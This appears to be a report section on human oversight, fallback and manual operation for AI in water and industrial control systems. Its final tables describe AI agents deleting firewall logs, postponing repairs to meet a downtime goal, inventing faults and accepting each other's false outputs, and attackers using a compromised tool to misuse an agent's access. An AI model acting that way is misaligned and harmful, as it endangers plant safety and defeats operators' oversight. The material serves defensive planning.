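A person on the loop can prevent harm only if the fault takes longer to become dangerous than the person takes to respond. In an invented example, a waterworks considers 2.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre dangerous and sets an alarm at 1.0. The AI then develops a fault, and the chlorine level starts rising from 0.6 by 0.05 a minute.

The alarm sounds after 8 minutes, which leaves 20 minutes before the level becomes dangerous. The control-room operator takes 2 minutes to find the right screen, 8 to have a colleague test a water sample, and 3 to decide what to do and switch the pump to manual. These steps take 13 minutes in total, leaving 7 to spare.

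If *L* is the dangerous level, *r* is the rate of rise and *t* is the time a person needs, the alarm must sound by the time the level reaches *L* − *rt*. Here that is 2.0 − 0.05 × 13, or 1.35. But if the only person on duty at night is 30 minutes away, the formula gives 0.5, which is below the normal level. No alarm setting would give that person enough time, so automatic equipment would have to cut the dose.

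| What the AI does | Time before harm | Time a person needs | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends replacing a bearing | Weeks | A day | A person approves each recommendation |
| Sets the chlorine dose | 20 minutes after the alarm | 13 minutes | The AI acts within limits, with an early alarm and an automatic cut-off |
| Adjusts pressure every 100 milliseconds | Seconds | Minutes | Fixed limits and separate protective equipment |

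AI can also leave people less time to act. In the leaking-drum simulation by Vyas and Mercangöz, the agent's unchecked commands cut the time before a shutdown from about 36 minutes to 13. A control-room operator who needed 20 minutes to find the leak would have found it before the shutdown without the agent, but not with it.

### Why monitoring is difficult

The 13 minutes in the chlorine example depend on the control-room operator being alert and knowing what the plant has been doing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation undermines both. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to handle the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. But someone who rarely controls the process gets little practice and has no up-to-date picture of its condition. Bainbridge also noted that even a motivated person cannot watch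 effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. More reliable automation can therefore leave its supervisor less prepared for a failure.

Two later papers support the argument. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites 1995 work by Endsley and Kiris, who found that people who monitor a system detect failures later and need time to work out what it is doing before they can intervene. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same problem among programmers who review AI-written code and become so detached from it that they struggle to find and fix even simple faults.

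This conflicts with the claim by CISA and its partners that one benefit of human oversight is keeping people trained for emergencies. Watching a screen may not do that. Staff are more likely to stay prepared if they regularly diagnose faults and control the process themselves.

### AI advice in the control room

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups of 23. The first group had basic alarms and paper procedures. The second also had a system that prioritised important alarms, the third had that system and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI assistant. The assistant detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and gave a shortened list of recovery steps.

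The analysis covered 87 people, each of whom dealt with three faults. In the two simpler faults, which affected the pressure in a methanol tank, the AI group reacted and recovered faster than the group with the same alarms and procedures but no AI. The AI group also had fewer alarms and better overall performance.

In the third, harder fault, a cooling problem set off many alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor, and participants had to keep the plant running safely for 18 minutes. The only statistically significant difference on this fault was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but it gives no good evidence that the assistant helped when the control room was busiest.

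Alarm prioritisation seems to have helped more with this fault. The group with prioritised alarms made significantly fewer errors than the group with basic alarms and kept the reactor under control for longer, although its cooling adjustments were less accurate. An infrastructure operator with a badly organised alarm system might therefore benefit more from fixing that system than from adding AI.

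The experiment provides little evidence about bad advice, because the AI itself did not fail in any of the three scenarios. A study of a real control room has the same gap. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) studied software that helps staff at TenneT, the Dutch high-voltage grid operator, prevent overloaded power lines. All eight senior control-room operators who use the tool took part. They scored 90 out of 100 on a set of tasks, and their trust in AI averaged 69. Three of them also rated the tool's usability at 92 on average and reported almost no extra workload.

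The tool may reduce blind acceptance because it shows staff several possible actions, with evidence for and against each, and lets them choose. It also looks as far as 24 hours ahead, so staff have time to think. But Viebahn and colleagues did not test whether staff would notice a poor set of options, and they warn that results could differ under stress or a high workload.

Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, propose a similar approach for faster decisions. Their display gives the AI's leading diagnosis and lets operators call up alternatives with confidence levels. It also shows whether a faulty sensor might have skewed the diagnosis. A countdown to the reactor's automatic shutdown would help operators decide whether there is time for an independent check. The paper describes the design but does not test it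 on people.

### Alarm overload

Control rooms had too many alarms long before they used AI. In July 1994, an explosion damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two control-room operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. That is one every 2.4 seconds, too fast for anyone to assess them all.

The industry has since adopted benchmarks for alarm rates. Under ISA-18.2, a US standard for alarm management, an average of about one alarm per person every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and about two is the most a person can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood.

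A plant can use these benchmarks to set a limit before it installs AI. The worn waterworks pump that caused 114 false alarms a month would add only about one every six hours. If a larger company had a similar model on each of 100 worn pumps and sent every alarm to one person, that person would get about 2.6 false alarms every ten minutes, which exceeds the manageable rate even without genuine alarms. The company could send bearing warnings to the maintenance planner instead, since a forecast of a failure in three weeks does not need an immediate response from the control room.

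### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and ignore contrary information. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Skitka and colleagues showed in 1999 that people followed automated advice they would not have given themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. The best evidence on how people handle bad AI advice comes from medicine.

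*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
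|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions came from a simulated system with a deliberately high error rate, so these figures do not predict error rates in hospitals or plants.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to model drift. They asked 48 physicians, counting 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

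The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned the decline unprompted, and only 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. This was despite an extra clue in the last ten recordings, where the picture of the heart sound did not match the audio.

Half of the physicians had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer. They did no better overall than the other group and scored lower in the last ten recordings (52% against 65%), although answering first should have encouraged independent thinking. Their initial answers did not get significantly worse as the AI's performance declined. They could still do the task, but they abandoned correct answers when the AI disagreed.

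A plant could apply that result by recording the technician's own assessment before showing the AI's, and sending any disagreement to a second person. The technician would then not have to decide alone whether to trust the AI. Tracking disagreements over time would also help, since a rising number could be a sign of a decline that no individual had noticed.

These studies have clear limits as evidence about industrial plants. Interpreting heart sounds and mammograms requires difficult judgements, whereas a pressure gauge gives a number. The AI in the heart-sound experiment also deteriorated much faster than most industrial models would. But a gradual decline might be even harder to notice, and a control-room operator has other work to do.

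### Would the recommended training help?

CISA and its partners recommend teaching OT staff the fundamentals of AI and threat modelling so that they can interpret and validate an AI system's output. Staff should also know what to do when the output is invalid, and written procedures should cover both how they normally work with the AI and how they intervene. The agencies suggest that technicians also use their own senses, so they might check a bearing alarm by listening to the pump or feeling its casing.

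General warnings about AI errors are unlikely to be enough. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which participants classified patterns of dark and light cells with help from an AI that gave wrong advice on one type of pattern. Participants who had been warned made errors on 32% of these patterns, and those who had not been warned made errors on 35%. People working without AI made errors on only 4%. The warning may have had a more lasting benefit, because error rates in the second phase were 15% with the warning and 24% without it.

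Checking another source is more promising, but staff need to know when to do it and how much weight to give the result. The heart sounds gave the physicians independent evidence, and many still followed the AI. An instruction such as "Measure the vibration before every bearing replacement, and call an engineer if it is below 2.5 millimetres per second" doesn't depend on the technician becoming suspicious, as "Check the pump if the alarm seems wrong" does.

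That rule would catch false alarms but not missed failures, because nobody would have a reason to visit a pump the model hadn't flagged. The waterworks would also need to inspect some unflagged pumps. It could train staff to spot both kinds of error by showing them false AI output on a simulator and recording how long they take to notice. Those times would also provide a more realistic response time for the calculation above than a manager's guess.

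### Autonomous control at ENEOS

The strongest practical case for active AI comes from an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. A distillation column there purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Two valves control the liquid level in the column and its use of waste heat. Yokogawa, which supplied the AI, reports in *"A world's first" is now routine* that staff had tried and failed to automate the valves with conventional controls, partly because changes in the weather disturbed the process.

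In August 2020, ENEOS and Yokogawa began work on a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. It trained on a simulator built from plant data, so its early mistakes did no damage. Engineers then reviewed its behaviour and sent it back for more training if they could not explain its actions or see a clear energy benefit.

The system next served as passive AI for six months. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that control-room operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The system then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Yokogawa (2022) announced this as a world first. Yokogawa (2023) reported that ENEOS agreed to officially adopt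 the system after almost a year of field testing.

The AI has run for more than four years. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said at a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that it had caused no model-related problems in that time. In its first year, it handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control.

The AI adjusts valves without human approval for each movement, but it works within rule-based limits. The plant also kept its existing alarms and interlocks, which block or stop unsafe actions, and control-room operators can turn the AI off and return to the conventional system. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. The project predates the guidance but did much of what it advises, including trying established technology first and testing in stages.

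The case still does not show that control-room operators can reliably judge such a system. During the 35-day run, some operators phoned a member of the plant's staff to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Those movements turned out to be good. An operator who sees an unfamiliar action may not be able to tell a better strategy from a fault, and a phone call takes time. Giving operators clear permission to stop the AI without asking would remove that delay but lead to some unnecessary stops.

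It was also a favourable application because the process was probably slow enough for people to intervene. Control-room operators had adjusted the valves only about every 15 minutes. All the published accounts come from Yokogawa or coverage it sponsored. Four years without a problem on one column is limited evidence about rare failures. If problems occurred at random at a constant average rate of one every 16 months, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in four years.

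### Can a human check make things worse?

ENEOS's success supports the broader objection that if people mostly accept what the AI recommends, requiring their approval slows the process without making it safer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approval of every decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, and says it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. A nominal check may even do harm if managers rely on it instead of an automatic safeguard.

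The heart-sound experiment provides some support for this objection. When the AI was 90% accurate, physicians using it were only 81% accurate, so they would have done better to accept every answer. But when the AI was wrong every time, they still got 58% right. If all errors were equally serious and the AI was always in one of those two conditions, human review would raise average accuracy only if the AI was completely broken more than about 13% of the time, and few plants would keep a system that unreliable.

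But some errors in a plant are more serious than others. Replacing a good bearing wastes some money, while a prolonged chlorine overdose could injure people. A check that causes several needless replacements but prevents one overdose may be well worth having. The calculation also leaves out safeguards other than human review. An automatic cut-off, for example, could stop the overdose without slowing ordinary decisions.

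The better reply to the objection is to use human approval only where it can work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* argues that a person in the loop provides oversight only if they understand the system's state, have the authority and time to act, and don't have too much to supervise. For the waterworks, that favours having people approve bearing replacements and changes to safety limits, but not pressure adjustments made ten times a second.

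People also need to be able to do more than accept or reject an AI's recommendations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of an air traffic controller who can change a recommendation, consult a pilot or supervisor, or switch off some of the AI's functions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) accepts full AI control of simple functions if people can take detailed control when a fault occurs.

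A person's attempt to take over from an AI can fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures in people's dealings with AI agents. In 152 of them the failure went undetected, in 60 the person saw it too late to act, and in 42 the person tried to intervene but did not regain control. These were general software agents, and a collection of failures cannot show how often each kind occurs in normal use. But those 42 cases are a good reason to test the off switch as well as the AI. During a trial, the waterworks could have a control-room operator press the switch while the AI is setting the chlorine dose, and time how long the AI's commands keep reaching the pump.

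## How does a plant keep running when the AI fails?

An off switch is useful only if something else can run the process once the AI has stopped. CISA and its partners therefore advise infrastructure operators to make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or to manual operation. They want AI systems to "fail gracefully", without disrupting critical operations. Four pieces of advice follow:

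- **Set thresholds for fallback.** Decide in advance when the plant will return to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety threshold.
- **Maintain a known good state.** Record what safe behaviour looks like, so that staff know when to repair something or restore it from a backup.
- **Plan a way around the AI.** Work out how to bypass or replace it.
- **Update the emergency plans.** Add the new ways of failing to functional safety procedures and incident response plans, with steps for attacks on the AI and for failures that nobody caused on purpose.

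The agencies don't specify threshold values, a time limit for handing control to a person, or how often to run drills. One set of numbers could hardly suit both a dam and a railway, but this leaves infrastructure operators to make the hardest decisions themselves.

### Three different steps

The phrase "traditional automation or manual" covers two very different changes, and a safe shutdown is different again.

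| Step | Failures it answers | What must still work | What the plant loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI to conventional automation | The AI stops, loses its connection or gives bad output | The PLC, its fixed logic and the sensors it uses | Mostly efficiency |
| Automation to manual operation | The PLC or SCADA software fails, or attackers lock staff out | Pumps, valves, hand controls and enough trained people | Speed, precision and staff time |
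| Safe shutdown | Neither machines nor people can keep the process within its limits | Cut-off equipment, or a person who can reach the switch | The service itself |

A plant does not have to take these steps in order. If chlorine passes its safety limit, the cut-off should stop the dosing pump immediately. If an attacker has used the AI's account to change the PLC, returning control to the PLC could make matters worse, so staff should switch directly to manual operation.

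A shutdown can also cause harm. Stopping a waterworks prevents a chlorine overdose, but the town's water tower starts to empty. SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* explains that a tower keeps the pipes under pressure while the pumps are down. If nobody can refill the tower, the pressure drops, contaminated water may get sucked into the pipes, and the utility may have to tell people to boil their water.

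Passive AI needs only a simple fallback. If the bearing model fails, the waterworks can return to fixed vibration limits and weekly checks with a handheld meter, and a delay of a day or two will rarely matter. But the waterworks needs to have kept the meter and someone who can use it.

### A fallback for chlorine dosing

Suppose an AI system sends the waterworks' PLC a new chlorine set point every 10 seconds, always between 0.4 and 0.8 milligrams per litre. The PLC runs the dosing pump. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

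The engineers have kept the PLC's old fixed rule, a constant set point of 0.6 milligrams of chlorine per litre. They have also added a rule that needs no chlorine sensor, under which the pump adds 0.9 milligrams of chlorine to each litre of water. About 0.3 milligrams react with impurities, which leaves 0.6 milligrams per litre.

| Trigger | What the PLC checks | What the PLC does |
|---|---|---|
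| Output out of bounds | Three set points in a row are outside 0.4–0.8 | Ignores each bad value, then changes to a set point of 0.6 |
| Signal lost | No new message has arrived for 30 seconds | Changes to a set point of 0.6 |
| Sensors disagree | Two chlorine sensors differ by more than 0.2 for 60 seconds | Ignores both sensors and doses by water flow |

In each case the PLC also alerts the control-room operator and blocks the AI until a person re-enables it. The PLC has to do the checking because a crashed AI cannot report that it has crashed. Each message should also contain a number that increases by one each time, so that the PLC can detect frozen software, which might otherwise repeat the same valid set point for hours.

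The third trigger needs its own rule because the constant set point relies on a chlorine sensor. Here is what would happen if that sensor got stuck:

1. At minute 0, the real chlorine level is 0.6, but the sensor sticks at 0.5. The AI's set point is 0.6, so the PLC adds more chlorine. The real level starts to rise by 0.05 a minute.
2. Just after minute 2, the level passes 0.7. The second sensor, which works, now differs from the first by more than 0.2.
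3. At minute 3, the level is 0.75 and the disagreement has lasted 60 seconds. The PLC shuts out the AI, starts dosing by flow and alerts the control-room operator.
4. By minute 16, after 13 minutes of checks, the control-room operator has confirmed that the first sensor is wrong. The PLC continues to dose by flow until a technician repairs it.

A fallback must not depend on the part that failed. If the PLC had returned to the constant set point instead, it would have kept adding chlorine in response to the false reading.

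Suppose the dosing pump has also jammed at high speed, so changing the rule has no effect. The level reaches 1.4 by minute 16 and would reach the dangerous level of 2.0 at minute 28. The control-room operator can stop the pump by hand with 12 minutes to spare, compared with 7 for the alarm at 1.0 in the earlier example. An alarm connected to the stuck sensor would never sound.

If the only person on duty is 30 minutes away, even the earlier alert comes too late. A separate cut-off set at 1.6 would stop the pump at minute 20. The works could then no longer disinfect the water and would have to stop sending it out. If a full tank holds 600 cubic metres, the town uses 40 an hour and the works keeps 200 in reserve for pressure and firefighting, the town has 10 hours of water, or two and a half if the tank was only half full when the trouble began.

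### Choosing the thresholds

Thresholds that are too tight cause needless fallbacks. If the difference between two healthy sensors is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, about one reading in 16,000 will show a gap of more than 0.2 by chance. With a reading every 10 seconds, that is about 200 false triggers a year. Requiring the gap to last a minute would remove nearly all of them if the errors are independent, but would also slow the response.

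The three triggers also miss an AI that sends a wrong set point within its limits. In hot weather, chlorine breaks down faster in the pipes, so the town might need a set point of 0.7. If the AI kept sending 0.4, no trigger would fire, because the value would be within limits, the messages would arrive on time, and the sensor readings at the works would agree. To catch this, the waterworks needs a threshold based on results. For example, it could return to the fixed rule if chlorine at the far end of town stays below 0.2 for an hour.

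The plant also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If the AI resumed control whenever its connection came back, an unreliable link could switch the process back and forth repeatedly. It is better for a person to find the cause of the failure before the AI resumes control. The switch should often be gradual, both to and from the AI. A sudden change from 0.8 to 0.6 does little harm in chlorine dosing, but a sudden change in pump speed can send a damaging pressure wave through the pipes.

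### Google's cooling system

Google has used a similar fallback in its data centres. In 2016, its AI laboratory DeepMind used machine learning to recommend cooling settings, which staff applied. By August 2018, AI was controlling the cooling directly at several sites, as Google and DeepMind described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*.

Every five minutes, a cloud-based AI took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different actions would affect energy use. It discarded actions it had low confidence in, chose the best remaining one and sent it to the data centre. The local control system checked the action against its own limits before carrying it out. If something went wrong, control passed smoothly to the rules the site would otherwise have used, and staff could leave AI mode at any time.

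Energy savings rose from about 12% at the start to about 30% after nine months. Google kept the AI within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings for greater safety. In 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* reported tests of a related approach at two commercial facilities, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%.

The design gives the local system the final check, as in the chlorine example, but it does not fit the agencies' preference for push-based architectures because a cloud service sends commands into the plant. The 2018 article is a company's description of its own safeguards and does not report how often the fallback operated or whether it ever failed.

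### Keeping the fallback in working order

A plant that installs AI may stop maintaining the fixed rules that the AI replaced. If the waterworks changes its filters, the water may use up less chlorine, and the fixed rule's dose of 0.9 grams per cubic metre would then be too high. Nobody would notice while the AI was in control. Change reviews should therefore cover the fixed rules and the pumps' hand controls as well as the AI.

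The known good state needs upkeep too. The waterworks would have to keep both a record of normal readings and saved copies of the PLC program, the AI model and their settings.

Restoring an old copy of the model helps after a bad update or an attack, if the copy predates the problem. It does not fix drift, because an older copy would make the same mistakes about a plant that has since changed.

Backups can also contain an attacker's changes. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert issued with the Environmental Protection Agency, advises checking a backup for malicious logic before using it. At least one organisation found altered PLC files after noticing that its ladder logic differed between sites.

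### An incident plan for AI

When an AI system starts giving strange commands, staff may not know whether it has a fault or an attacker. An incident plan should work either way. The agencies do not write one out, but the waterworks' plan might be:

1. Shut the AI out, and measure the chlorine by hand to find out what the process is really doing.
2. Decide whether to trust the PLC. If staff cannot log in, or its program differs from the saved copy, go to manual operation.
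3. Copy the AI's logs and model file before anyone restarts or wipes its computer.
4. Use the AI inventory to find everything that relies on the AI's output, and check it.
5. Tell the supplier, because the same model may be failing at other plants, and report a suspected attack to the authorities.
6. Restore a clean version, test it away from the live plant, and have a named person approve its return.

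The second step determines how much work follows. If only the AI has failed, the PLC can run the process for months. If staff cannot trust the PLC, they have to run the plant themselves, and recovery may be slow. Hoffman reports that in the 2025 industrial security survey by the training organisation SANS, plants detected nearly half of incidents within 24 hours but took more than a month to remedy almost a fifth.

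### What happened when plants went manual

The best evidence on manual operation comes from attacks on conventional controls and office computers. None of the following cases involved an AI failure, so they are evidence about the second step in the table, not the first.

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the devices that linked the control rooms to the substations, so staff could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove out and closed them by hand, and power returned within about six hours. The control centres were still not fully operational more than two months later, so manual operation had to continue long after the outage ended.

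In March 2019, ransomware spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. Its smelters kept running with more manual work, but a week after the attack, the division that makes aluminium profiles was producing only 70–80% of its normal output, except for one unit that had almost stopped. The company estimated the cost of the first week at 300–350 million kroner, mostly from lost sales and margins in that division. A factory with working machines and skilled staff can still lose production when it cannot access its orders and other records.

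### The 2026 attacks on water systems

The attacks on American water systems in 2026 are closer to the waterworks example. From 27 July, attackers reached PLCs exposed to the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords, so staff could not monitor the equipment and sometimes could not control it. The FBI alert lists loss of pressure and flooding among the effects, and says the damage depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. Falling back from AI to the PLCs would not have helped, because the attackers had disabled them.

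On 30 July, the FBI knew of incidents in at least seven states. By October, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reported attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. CISA (2026) said in a July alert that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations". According to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, the agency later said that none had caused significant disruption, which is consistent with the alert only if a boil-water notice does not count as significant.

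More detail is available on three Minnesota cities. CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026) covers Plymouth, the City of Maple Plain's press releases (2026) cover Maple Plain, and the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) covers Braham. Two ransomware attacks on water plants are useful comparisons. Cowley Post's *City details efforts to fully recover from cyber attack* describes the September 2024 attack in Arkansas City, Kansas, and DysruptionHub (2026) describes the March 2026 attack in Minot, North Dakota.

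| City | Time without normal controls | Staffing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plymouth | About a day and a half | Extra staff, with crews visiting sites | No effect on water levels or quality |
| Maple Plain | About two days | Public works staff under a local emergency | No interruption |
| Braham | Still operating by hand a week later | Two people in the department | A few hours with only stored water |
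| Minot | About 16 hours | Plant staff | Water stayed safe |
| Arkansas City | Not given | Round-the-clock shifts, overtime, retired and outside operators | No interruption, but costs of $163,751 before insurance |

Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, lost contact with 14 wastewater pumping stations at about 12:30 a.m. on a Monday. Two water towers also stopped sending pressure readings. The city disconnected its systems from outside networks. MPR News' *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems* (2026) reports that workers went to the stations and towers to make sure they were running. The City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026) says crews restored the links on Tuesday afternoon. Michael Thompson, the public works director, said wastewater could have backed up into basements if the stations had stopped pumping and nobody had noticed quickly.

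Visiting sites takes a lot of people. If each of 14 stations needed 20 minutes, including the drive, one crew would need 4 hours and 40 minutes to visit them all. If a station could overflow two hours after its pump stopped, the city would need three crews just to visit every station in time.

In Braham, a city of about 1,700, the attack shut down the well and treatment plant. For a time the city had only the water in its tower, according to Fortune (2026), and it asked residents to use less. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that the interruption lasted a couple of hours. The water in the tower gave staff time to fix the problem before the city ran out.

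"Manual operation" meant different things in different cities. Braham's mayor said that staff were running the plant manually instead of remotely, so they had to be inside the building to change anything. That is less demanding than controlling every pump by hand. In Plymouth, much of the work was checking equipment that had lost its communications. These cities showed that they could manage without remote control for a while, but not necessarily that they could run without any automation.

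The public cases may also be unrepresentative. WNOV (2026) reported that only four of about 30 affected Minnesota systems were publicly known. The fourth, South St. Paul, also had to run its drinking water system manually. The FBI's reports of flooding and lost pressure suggest that some utilities elsewhere had more serious problems.

This kind of trouble can happen without an attacker. In July 2025, a computer problem in Golden Valley, Minnesota, led to a shutdown and a boil-water advisory for three suburbs, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Perfect storm’ led to Twin Cities suburban boil water advisory* (2025).

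### Could most plants last 48 hours?

Only 15% of respondents to the 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey, which SANS published on 10 November, said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, by the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, cites this figure, as quoted by The IT Nerd (2026) in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*.

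*Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports a SANS survey of 696 industrial security professionals. In it, 15% thought their sites could run by hand for more than 48 hours, but 40% did not know, so the result does not mean that the other 85% would fail. If everyone answered the question, about 45% gave some other answer, and a quarter of those who had an opinion thought their site could last that long.

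The respondents gave their own judgement, not the results of a drill. Seven security companies sponsored the survey, and several sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. Still, the large share of "don't know" answers suggests that many sites had not recently practised for two days, because their staff would then have known. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, contrasts the engineers' doubts with the confidence of chief information security officers. In a separate survey, according to Hinton, every security executive who answered expected production to continue after an attack.

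In 2023, SANS found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running their engineering systems in a reduced or manual capacity during an incident. The later 15% figure is not evidence of a decline, because a plant can have a plan and practise it for an afternoon without being able to keep running for two days.

Staffing makes 48 hours a difficult limit. If one person must be in the plant at all times, two people can cover two days by alternating 12-hour shifts, working 24 hours each, but to cover a week each would have to work 84 hours. A two-person department like Braham's could get through a weekend that way but would soon need outside help.

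### Keeping manual skills

CISA and its partners warn that operators may lose manual skills. That loss would make long periods of manual operation even harder. Neither the agencies nor the water cases provide measurements of how fast skills fade in a plant. Arkansas City, for example, may have used retired staff for their experience or simply because it needed more people.

Turnover adds to the problem. If 15% of the waterworks' control-room staff leave and are replaced each year, then five years after the AI arrives, 56% of the team will have joined since then. These people may never have set a chlorine dose themselves, so the works needs to teach them from the beginning, preferably while it still employs someone who remembers how.

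The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency advise utilities to practise manual operation and routinely test their fail-safes, backups and standby systems. SANS recommends that IT, OT, engineering and operations teams rehearse together using realistic scenarios. In a tabletop discussion, teams can discover that two people each expected the other to call the supplier, but they have to check the equipment itself to find a hand valve that has rusted shut.

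The waterworks could use three kinds of drill:

- **A shift without AI, every month.** The PLC runs on its fixed rules, and the control-room operator chooses any changes. This tests the rules as well as the people.
- **Half a day by hand, twice a year.** Staff control the dosing pump at the machine, test water samples and write readings on paper. They start with a full tank and leave the chlorine cut-off switched on.
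- **A surprise fault on a simulator, every few months.** The sessions that teach staff to spot false AI output can also include stuck sensors and lost messages.

These intervals are only a starting point. If staff make more mistakes in the second half-day drill than in the first, the six-month interval is too long. If a night shift on the simulator takes 25 minutes to finish work that the dosing plan allows 13 minutes for, the works has to set its triggers earlier or rely more on the automatic cut-off.

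Rotating operators matters because the same experienced person may otherwise volunteer every time. With six control-room operators and one AI-free shift a month, each gets two turns a year. At three shifts a day, the AI is off for about 1% of its operating time, and the plant loses only the AI's efficiency gains during that shift. If the waterworks cannot run a shift without the AI on a quiet day with everyone prepared, it should fix the fallback before giving the AI any more control.

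## Does the advice hold for AI agents?

Most of the AI in the examples so far does one task, such as predicting bearing failures or setting a chlorine dose. An AI agent can choose among many actions and combine them, which makes it harder to set limits in advance.

CISA and its partners include AI agents in the scope of the guidance but discuss them only briefly. In a four-sentence paragraph, they define agents, list uses such as optimising maintenance schedules, and add that error-checking can help keep an agent's outputs within expected bounds. They also list agents in the business networks row of the table of AI uses.

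The same row of the table mentions "autonomous defense for both OT and IT systems". Such software might block a command or disconnect a device, so it could affect the plant's process from the business network. The agencies don't discuss how to supervise it.

### Which measures carry over

Much of the advice applies to agents unchanged. The waterworks can still compare an agent with simpler alternatives, add it to the inventory, question the supplier, test it away from the live plant and keep a way to operate without it. A separate identity in the logs is even more useful for an agent than for a forecasting model, because an agent takes more actions that someone may later need to trace.

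Other measures fit best when AI only gives advice or controls a few known values. The guidance's one example of monitoring is a maintenance system that can only read plant data.

| Measure | What it assumes | What changes with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| One-way data flow | The AI needs no path back into the plant | The agent's work orders reach the plant through the people who follow them |
| Change management for recommendations | A person reviews each recommendation before anything happens | The agent may take several steps before anyone sees a result |
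| Safety thresholds | The output is a number with a safe range | "Close this work order" has no safe range |
| Logs of inputs and outputs | One input leads to one output | The agent may use tools or other agents in between |
| Statistical checks on predictions | Outputs are similar enough to plot on a chart | The agent's actions vary too much for one chart |

### Five groups of risk

Six of the nine agencies addressed agents directly in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), the 2026 agent guidance. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May. The guidance mainly covers agents that combine an LLM with tools, outside data, memory and a way of planning. Some can create sub-agents to handle parts of a task.

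The six agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with a scenario, usually from office computing. The waterworks examples here are invented.

| Risk group | The agencies' scenario | A similar problem at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then approves payments with the agent's broad access | An attacker compromises the agent's parts catalogue and uses its access to change work orders |
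| Design and configuration | A customer-support agent relies on old permission checks, which lets an attacker reach customer accounts | An agent can still read a contractor's files months after the job ended |
| Behaviour | An agent that installs updates also deletes firewall logs because a user asked it to | An agent with the goal of reducing pump downtime postpones repairs |
| Structure | Several agents pass unclear tasks to each other, overload the system and accept each other's false outputs | One agent invents a fault and another orders parts for it |
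| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment and nobody can tell which one caused an error | Nobody can tell whether the forecast or the scheduling agent picked the wrong pump |

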